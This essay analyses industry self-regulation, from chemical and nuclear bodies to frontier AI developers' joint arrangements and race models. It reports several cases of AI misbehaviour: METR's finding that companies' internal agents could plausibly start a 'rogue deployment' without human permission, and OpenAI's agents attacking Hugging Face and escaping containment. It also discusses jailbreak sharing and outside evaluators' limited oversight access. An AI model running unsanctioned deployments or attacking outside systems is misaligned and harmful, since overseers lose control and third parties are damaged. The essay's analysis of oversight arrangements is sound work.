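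Responsible Care provides a better test of outside checks, because it changed its rules. By October 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle. From 2005 it required all members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies before and after this requirement, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, though serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate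 improvement.

These results may reflect what the certifiers checked. According to Nash, the optional reviews of the 1990s confirmed that a company had a written plan for, say, a chemical spill on the road, but did not test whether the plan worked. If the later certificates were similar, a company could earn one without reducing its emissions. King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside coercion, such as the threat of government regulation. Responsible Care added the checks, but their effect also depends on whether anyone is willing to act on the problems auditors find.

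### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators had such a backstop. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn one another's grades in private, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, so each has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

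According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He called the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, after which the commission made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

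It is hard to tell which of these sanctions mattered most, but a comparison with Responsible Care helps. Its members also met regularly, and its leaders considered embarrassment the best way to press laggards, yet emissions did not fall faster. Embarrassment therefore probably wasn't enough by itself. It may have worked better on nuclear executives because inspectors had been inside the plants, while chemical companies graded themselves. The regulator's power to close a plant seems the most important difference. A shutdown stops an operator's revenue, which is a far heavier penalty than a higher premium or an awkward meeting, and an operator could not escape it by leaving the institute. The institute called on the commission only twice, but the threat may still have mattered, as it does in DeMarzo and colleagues' model.

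A case study cannot establish how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations improved safety. Nearly every operator joined at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for programmes in concentrated industries. Safety might also have improved a good deal without the institute, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

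Rees pointed to another advantage: regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. A utility with a local monopoly loses no customers when it spends more on safety, and it can share what it learns without helping a rival. After several states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors before and after these sales with reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. Safety did not deteriorate, and on some measures it improved. Protection from competition was therefore less essential than it had seemed, at least once the inspections were well established. But the new owners still faced the same institute, insurer and regulator, so the study cannot show how competing companies would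 behave without them.

### Rules and delay in standard-setting organisations

Researchers can count accidents and emissions, but the success of a body that writes standards for plugs or computer networks is harder to measure. Most studies therefore examine its rules, its patents or its speed.

Chiao and colleagues used the written policies of dozens of standard-setting organisations to test Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping. As the model predicts, organisations that favoured a technology's sponsor demanded fewer concessions from it, such as cheap or free licences. Organisations that insisted on free licences were also less likely to require members to disclose their patents, presumably because it matters less who owns a patent if nobody can charge for it. The pattern supports the model, but organisations in different industries chose these rules for many reasons. A written policy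 is also weak evidence of whether a court would enforce it, so the study is a better guide to what organisations ask for than to what users receive.

Hold-up theory assumes that a standard makes the patents included in it more valuable. Rysman and Simcoe (2008), in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations*, examined patents that companies had disclosed to four large organisations. Later patents cited them far more often than comparable patents and for many more years. The organisations may have chosen technologies that were already important, but citations were also higher after disclosure, which suggests that the organisations added to that importance. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since a committee is likely to take up a technology just as interest in it is growing. Citations also measure influence on later inventions, not royalties, so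 the study doesn't show whether patent owners used their stronger position to charge more.

Commercial value can also slow a committee down. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes many of the internet's technical standards by consensus. Between 1993 and 2003, as companies discovered how much money they could make from the internet, its members took longer and longer to agree on a standard. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would benefit. His best evidence is a comparison of proposed standards with documents that the task force published only for information. Both were becoming more technical and passed through the same busy organisation, but companies had much less reason to fight over a document that nobody had to follow. Greater commercial participation was associated with longer delays for standards relative to the informational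 documents. Farrell's model of vested interests predicts this, although the most lucrative standards may also have been the hardest to design.

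## What AI developers share through their joint bodies

Researchers could judge Responsible Care by comparing its members with thousands of other chemical plants. Nobody can do this for the companies that train the most capable AI models, because there are only a handful of them and their joint body dates only from 2023. Most of the evidence is what the companies and their partners have published about their arrangements. These documents are a good guide to what the companies agreed to exchange, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the exchange made any model safer.

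### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. The six do not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

The Forum is legally a trade association. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* gives its status as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees the executive director. It says it does not lobby, which is unusual for a trade association, but its members can still lobby on their own. Judging by the job titles in Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), four of the six directors worked in policy or public affairs.

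The Frontier Model Forum's board has no outside members. According to *Our purpose*, its founders planned an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the annual report does not mention one. Outside experts attend some of the Forum's working groups, such as the one on biological risks. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in 2024 and $3 million, or about $500,000 per member, in 2025. That can pay for meetings and technical reports, but probably not for regular inspections of six very large companies.

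#### Who can join

A member must be able to develop or deploy "frontier" models. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so companies somewhat behind the leaders can meet this requirement. In June 2026, for example, a developer could qualify with a model that beat everything already widely used in June 2025, even if several newer models were better.

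Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out further conditions, in a version from 2024. An applicant must:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review can delay or suspend a release;
- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
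- take part in the Forum's activities and fund its safety work for at least three years.

Most of these conditions concern procedures, not results. A company needs a review that may delay a release, but it does not have to show that a review has ever delayed one. Responsible Care's codes had the same weakness. The criteria also do not specify who judges the evidence, whether a rejected company can appeal, or the grounds for expelling a member.

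#### What the Forum has produced

Much of what the Forum publishes is guidance for its own members. In May 2025 it described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it had proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep inside the company. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed test result could help someone make a weapon. But the companies being tested jointly decide how much the public learns, and secrecy can also hide poor results.

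The Forum's members and several philanthropic donors also created the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research grant programme. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, write a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virology. The test, which regulators and academics can now also use, is one of the few benefits of the Forum's work that outsiders can examine. The independent institute that first ran the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over, so an association of AI developers now manages grants for research into the dangers of their products.

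### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent.
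- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about the attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Members' technical experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining the scope of the agreement, which the Forum describes as narrow and limited to major risks to national security and public safety. None of the three categories covers prices, customers' contracts or release dates. Only members receive the information. Sharing is voluntary, so a company that withholds a jailbreak does not breach the agreement.

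The third category is the most commercially sensitive. When a developer warns that its model can now plan a cyberattack, rivals also learn how far the developer has progressed. The announcement first refers to "capability advances" and only later to "capabilities of concern". Sharing a jailbreak is easier to justify, because the same trick may work on several companies' models and each company can fix its own without knowing the others' plans.

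Reports of flaws can still hurt a competitor. A week after Anthropic's Fable model became unavailable, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted that it was unclear whether the flaw Amazon had supposedly found was a jailbreak and, if so, how severe it was. Amazon and Anthropic are both in the Forum. Transformer cites a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House then began developing common measures of a jailbreak's severity, including how far it bypassed the safeguards and what capabilities it exposed. Such measures could also make the Forum's exchange more useful, since a company that reports a rival's flaw has a reason to exaggerate it.

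#### What members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. Members had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

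The update does not give the number of exchanges, an example of a flaw that a company fixed after a warning, or the name of anyone outside the Forum who checked its claims. It says that the system ensures antitrust compliance but does not explain how. By May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* listed only three public documents about the exchange in 14 months. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could publish how many warnings members exchanged and how long repairs took without revealing any jailbreak.

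#### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, here without permission from the other model's owner. In April 2026 it became public that AI developers were also exchanging information about distillation, and the companies said they were unsure how much they could lawfully share. The following month, Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) called for "clearer frameworks and protections" for sharing information. This is slightly at odds with the confident statement about antitrust compliance three months earlier, although lawyers may be comfortable with sharing jailbreaks but hesitate over sharing information about distillation.

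AI developers have reason to hesitate before sharing information about distillation. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so distillation can be a safety problem, but it also creates a cheaper competitor. Suppose one developer finds thousands of accounts sending its model similar questions in an unusual pattern. If it describes the pattern to the others, each can look for it and decide for itself whether to act. If it names the customer behind the accounts, they may all cut that customer off, much as lumber retailers used a list of wholesalers to decide whom to avoid. This would be especially harmful if the first developer had accused the customer wrongly.

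There is no public evidence that the exchange has reduced distillation. A fall in suspicious traffic would not prove it, because the people copying the models might have learned to hide better.

### Project Glasswing

The Forum's members share information about dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to a model that has such a capability. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public. Participants are supposed to use it to find and repair flaws in important systems before attackers get equally good models. The participants include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own models.

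Such selective access could raise an antitrust problem. Suppose two companies sell security software and only one can use the model. That company may find flaws that its rival misses, and so win customers. If Anthropic and the existing participants agreed to keep the rival out, the rival could call this a group boycott. Its case would be stronger if the participants included the rival's direct competitors and nobody had published the criteria for admission.

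The best reply is that Anthropic can choose its customers, and a developer that decides alone who may use its model has not conspired with anyone. Anthropic also has a plausible safety reason for being selective, because attackers could use the same model to find software flaws and exploit them. Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits, including people without access to the model.

This reply seems strong if Anthropic does decide alone. It would be weaker if participants could veto newcomers, or if the restrictions continued after similar models were widely available. A company with enough market power can also break US law without an agreement, by excluding rivals to gain or keep a monopoly. Published admission criteria would help with both problems, since a rejected company could see whether Anthropic had applied the same rules to everyone.

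The US government may also want a say in who gets access. According to Transformer, Anthropic reportedly expanded the project without the government's permission, but it was unclear whether this had influenced the White House's thinking about Fable.

### Testing one another's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let each other test the safety of models they had already released. Each relaxed some of the usual safeguards around its models so that the tests would examine the models themselves. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results that August.

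Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than its own models did, but that o3 behaved at least as well as its models in most tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which avoided many errors but made the models less useful.

The exercise showed that two close competitors could test each other's products and publish criticism. It could not show how either company trained or monitored the models it used internally, because neither gave the other access to them. The comparisons were also imperfect because each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models and knew better how to get good results from them. A company that expects its rival to test its models in return has a reason to go easy, and one that wants the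 rival's customers has a reason to be harsh. An outside evaluator has neither reason, though it may need the companies' goodwill.

### Outside evaluators

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried a more ambitious arrangement in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning text. They also provided confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it on what confidential information to disclose, and then wrote a public report that did not require the companies' approval.

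METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months. An evaluator that wrote only what the companies wanted to hear would probably have reached a less worrying conclusion.

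METR discloses that any company could withdraw without the public finding out, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR noted this only where it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor important to its assessment. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices. Without comparisons, the most careless company avoids the kind of embarrassment that the nuclear operators' institute used deliberately.

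#### Embedded evaluators

Later in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. In September, after details of the attack alarmed many people in the field, Anthropic said it would set up a programme of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

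OpenAI announced its AI safety programme in November, with assessors from four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they can see some internal models and training processes and talk to some employees. They can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

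OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This may be true, but an assessor can only ask for people she knows she needs. Internal messages matter for the same reason. In the boiler case, the most revealing evidence included a memo that an M&M executive had written for colleagues.

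OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". The three may have had personal reasons to criticise the company, but the published terms support their main point, since an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to talk to a colleague.

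### Public pledges and a planned standards body

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Unlike the Forum, it includes xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. But an auditor that a company chooses and pays has some of the same reasons as METR to avoid a dispute with that company.

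In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, made broader promises by signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security" alongside Canada, France and four other countries. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes commitments to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

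A planned standards body might add some enforcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the body with the other two companies. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, but unlike FINRA it would have no federal regulator above it. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

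Membership may be the most contentious question. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, says that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Some in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers who had no part in writing the standards. The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

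### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What is shared | Who may join | Who checks | What happens to a defaulter | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Forum members, with a trial planned for others | No outside checker named | No published penalty; sharing is voluntary | The categories and occasional updates |
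| Distillation exchange | Information about copying of models | Participating developers | No outside checker named | No published penalty | That the exchange exists |
| 2025 mutual tests | Access to released models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other | No published penalty | Both sets of results |
| Project Glasswing | Use of a restricted model | Organisations Anthropic selects | Anthropic | Presumably loses access | The purpose and some participants |
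| METR pilot | Internal models and confidential information | Four developers took part | The evaluator | Could leave silently | A public report with omissions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Some models, training processes and staff | Four organisations OpenAI selected | The assessors | No published penalty | Findings after OpenAI's redactions |
| White House accord | Internal controls open to an external auditor | Six companies signed | The external auditor | No legal penalty | The accord itself |

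A company that breaks its commitments risks little more than bad publicity, except perhaps in Glasswing. In several of the arrangements, outsiders would probably not notice the breach. The diamond dealers' club, by contrast, tells the whole trade who has failed to pay.

### Evidence of effects

The companies say they aim to reduce the risk of serious harm, but the documented results are mostly products and disclosures: a virology test that regulators can use, two sets of test results and METR's public report. No public study has measured whether membership of the Forum reduces jailbreaks, accidents or misuse, or how Glasswing affects successful cyberattacks. It is too early to expect such studies of the embedded assessors or the White House accord.

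The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence against these arrangements. OpenAI belonged to the Forum, had taken part in METR's pilot a few months earlier and still failed to contain its agents. But nobody knows how many other incidents shared warnings prevented, and one failure cannot show that incidents would have been just as frequent without cooperation. The attack seems to have had a clearer effect on the companies than earlier cooperation did, since the promises of embedded evaluators came only after it. A better test would be whether members repair a flaw faster when another member warns them than when they learn of it from the public. The Forum's members probably already have the dates needed to check this.

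## What the economic models imply for AI developers

Economic models can show what members stand to gain from AI developers' joint bodies, even without measurements of what those bodies achieve. Economists built the models of lobbying, cartels and private standards for other industries, and nobody has tested them on AI developers. Any conclusions they support about AI are therefore inferences, and their reliability depends on how closely AI resembles those industries.

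### Protecting models and seeking favours

In Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer's model, associations do the most good where firms keep too little of what they earn. AI developers are well protected as tenants or employers, but not as owners of AI models. A thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and a rival can distil the model through ordinary customer accounts, perhaps from a country where the developer could never collect damages. A joint effort against theft therefore resembles the case where associations help most. Developers who expect to keep the return on their research will do more of it. If members persuade a government to pursue thieves, developers outside the group benefit too.

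Distillation resembles the lobbying model less closely. In that model, whatever firms lose disappears from the economy, but customers can use a distilled model and may pay less for it. Suppose distillation costs a developer $50 million in profit and saves customers $30 million. Stopping it would strengthen the developer's incentive to do research, but customers would lose $30 million, which the lobbying model doesn't count.

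The largest developers also fit the model's harmful case, in which a small club of big firms in a country with dependable courts has the strongest reason to seek favours. There are few of these developers, and most are based in such a country. The favour could be a subsidy for data centres or a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A compulsory test that costs $10 million takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, but its members can still lobby on their own.

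One body can do both kinds of work at once, as in the middle range of the lobbying model. An AI consortium might do both for the simpler reason that both need the same powers. Members who can identify an account that copies models can also agree on whom to refuse as a customer. Members who write a test for dangerous capabilities can write one that suits their own models. It therefore makes more sense to judge each activity separately than to label the whole body. The relevant questions are whether outsiders can use the protection and whether a rule costs small rivals much more, relative to their size, than it costs members.

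### Whether scarce chips would hold a cartel together

Levine and colleagues argue that large cartels often fail because members who can expand cheaply have too much to gain from cheating. A developer with no spare chips or electricity cannot quickly serve twice as many customers, so scarcity should make an agreement to raise prices easier to sustain. Nobody has tested this for AI, and scarcity may not matter much because a handful of firms can collude fairly well even when expansion is cheap.

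Scarcity would help much less with an agreement to slow research, because a developer can move its existing computing power, or compute, from customers to research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers who each use 50% of their compute to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If they all adopted the pace that maximised their joint payoff, the share for capability research would fall to 0.06% and the share for customers would rise to almost 95%. A developer could then cheat without new chips. It would lose some revenue by serving fewer customers, but its rivals might find the switch harder to detect than a price cut.

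### Why competition might lower safety

Antitrust law protects competition because it usually benefits customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build AI in which competition can instead make everyone worse off. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

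A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

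An agreement on safety could help every team. With five teams and full enmity, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a one-in-five chance of working, so each team succeeds only 4% of the time. If all five chose full safety, each would succeed 20% of the time. But any team could then improve its chances by cutting its safety slightly, so the agreement would need enforcement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing to depart from the competitive outcome.

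*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, compares an AI race that makes products less safe to a price war. In both, companies would do better if they all held back, but each has a reason not to. Customers gain from a price war, but the AI race can hurt both them and the public. Askell and colleagues think cooperation is more likely when companies trust one another, share large gains from it, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if everyone cheats.

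Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on an advantage to being first. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and some scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Even when being first is profitable, a race to the bottom is not inevitable. Drug companies profit from reaching the market early, but regulation, liability and customers' concerns make unsafe products expensive. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm could fall on people other than the customers.

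### Formal models from 2025 and 2026

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they shift resources towards speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

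This gives companies a selfish reason to support common rules, which relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. But according to the same article, limiting compute can backfire in an industry with few firms, since developers with more compute may spend more on safety as well as on speed.

In Gan's model, developers compete for a commercial prize and risk a catastrophe that would destroy all their businesses. With three developers, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but gets the full advantage of arriving earlier.

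| | Time from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| All adopt the best common pace | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces the assumed racing speed. With a starting risk of 25%, the best common pace still cuts the risk to about 4%.

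The models are less clear on whether one developer can slow the others. According to the University of Chicago article, a credible commitment by one firm should lead its rivals to slow down. In Gan's example, rivals do slow down, but only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. If the prize is smaller, rivals may respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

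Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would hold back without an agreement. Disaster can strike once the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily. In one of their examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a measure of how dangerous an all-out race would be:

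- Below 0.5, racing is a stable outcome, and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or a safe pace can sustain itself, though both firms would prefer the safe pace.
- Above 1, a safe pace can sustain itself, and racing regardless of the circumstances cannot.

Talks between the firms might be most useful in the middle range, where they could help the firms settle on the outcome both prefer, much as students in the pricing experiments settled on a high price. Fudenberg and Koh do not test whether talks would have this effect. The firms in their model count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of risk that the public would find intolerable. If safety has already fallen far enough behind, the leading firm keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise produce a safe pace.

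#### Whether developers should know one another's progress

The models differ on whether a race is safer when developers know how capable their rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

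The difference probably comes from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close encourages them to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, so being visible discourages them from speeding up. For the Frontier Model Forum, this suggests that sharing news of dangerous capabilities could support restraint if members have agreed how to respond, but could otherwise intensify a race. Nobody has tested this on the Forum's information exchange.

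*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and that those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Companies may behave differently, but if they behave similarly, an agreement among the leading developers would leave out those most tempted to take risks.

### What firms' willingness to agree reveals

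In the models by Gan and by Armstrong and colleagues, developers cannot profit from a slowdown by charging customers more, but real developers might. As an example with invented numbers, suppose three identical firms sell an AI service at a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each unit costs 10 to supply and does harm worth h to people outside the industry.

If the firms choose their outputs independently, each supplies 22.5 units. Total output is 67.5, the price is 32.5 and joint profit is 1,518.75. As a cartel, they would supply 45 units in total at a price of 55 and earn 2,025. Excluding the harm, the combined gain of buyers and firms is 759.375 lower under the cartel. The cartel also cuts output by 22.5 units, so it raises welfare only if the harm per unit, h, exceeds 759.375/22.5, or 33.75.

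| Harm per unit, h | Best output | Welfare under competition | Welfare under the cartel | Firms' gain from the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 3,797 | 3,038 | 506 |
| 20 | 70 | 2,447 | 2,138 | 506 |
| 30 | 60 | 1,772 | 1,688 | 506 |
| 40 | 50 | 1,097 | 1,238 | 506 |
| 60 | 30 | −253 | 338 | 506 |

The firms gain 506 from the cartel at every level of harm, so their willingness to join is not evidence that the harm is large. The firms also wouldn't choose the right amount of restraint. At h = 30, a cut to 60 units would help, but the cartel cuts too much, and at h = 60 it cuts too little.

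A commitment that costs the firms money would be better evidence that they fear the harm. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, discuss a "Windfall Clause", under which companies would give up a large amount of profit. They analyse its legality rather than companies' incentives, but the idea applies here. If the three firms promised their extra 506 to a public fund, higher prices would no longer explain why they wanted to agree.

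The example uses output to represent the pace of development, which is a serious simplification. A company can slow its research without selling less, and in Gan's model the common pace more than doubles the share of compute that serves customers. Existing services might therefore become cheaper while better ones arrive later. Gan cautions that this does not show that customers would gain, because the model has no prices.

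Harm in the example is also certain and proportional to output. In reality, a small delay could prevent a catastrophe or make no difference, depending on what developers did with the time. In Gan's calibration, if safety research produced nothing useful, slower development would only prolong the danger.

### Foreign and open-weight rivals

The example has no competitors outside the agreement. Suppose a foreign firm with the same costs joins the market. Without an agreement, each of the four firms supplies 18 units and the three domestic firms earn 972 together. If the three then act as one company, they cut their combined output from 54 to 30, but the foreign firm expands from 18 to 30. Their profit falls to 900, so this agreement is no longer profitable. A smaller cut could still be profitable if they could commit to it first. They would earn 1,012.5 by fixing their combined output at 45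 before the foreign firm chose its own.

The foreign firm increases its output by half the size of the deeper cut. If its units do more than twice as much harm as the others', the agreement increases total harm. Willingness to agree also becomes better evidence of the firms' motives, since firms that accept a loss must have some reason other than immediate profit. However, they could restore the cartel's profit by persuading the government to shut the foreign firm out, so a request for both a slowdown and a ban on foreign models would again leave their motives unclear.

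An open-weight model could undermine the agreement completely, because cloud companies could offer it. Suppose they would supply an equally good one at a price of 20. The three original firms could sell 80 units at that price, but if they cut their output to 45, the cloud companies would supply the other 35. The firms would lose 350 in profit without preventing any harm if the open model was equally harmful. If the open model was less capable, the agreement could still restrict the most advanced services.

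Gan is more favourable to openness, but under much stronger conditions. In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the best common pace. Releasing a finished model's weights falls well short of this, because the developer can keep its research private and gain a head start. Gan also does not consider that published findings would reach foreign rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race that could represent the United States and China, but it assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so it cannot show what happens when one side is more careful.

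### Liability for harm

Liability can make firms hold back without an agreement. If each firm in the earlier example of three firms with no outside rivals must pay for all the harm it does, competition gives an output of 0.75(90 − h). This is below the best output of 90 − h as long as any output is worthwhile. The firms already supply too little because there are only three of them, and a cartel would reduce output further.

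Partial liability can also weaken the case for an agreement. At h = 40, the best output is 50. If firms pay for half the harm, they produce 52.5 under competition and 35 as a cartel, so competition is now much better. A cartel now raises welfare only if the harm exceeds about 49, up from 33.75. The firms would still earn 306 more as a cartel, so they might keep arguing for an agreement that the public no longer needed.

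These calculations assume that courts can measure the harm and that firms can pay for it. A company worth $500 billion that might cause $5 trillion of damage has at most a tenth of that to lose. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may therefore give too little weight to catastrophes, and that a court can hold a company liable only if the legal system survives and keeps up with the technology. If AI advances in sudden leaps, they think precautions through industry self-regulation or international oversight may work better than liability after the harm.

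## The 2026 dispute over a coordinated slowdown of AI development

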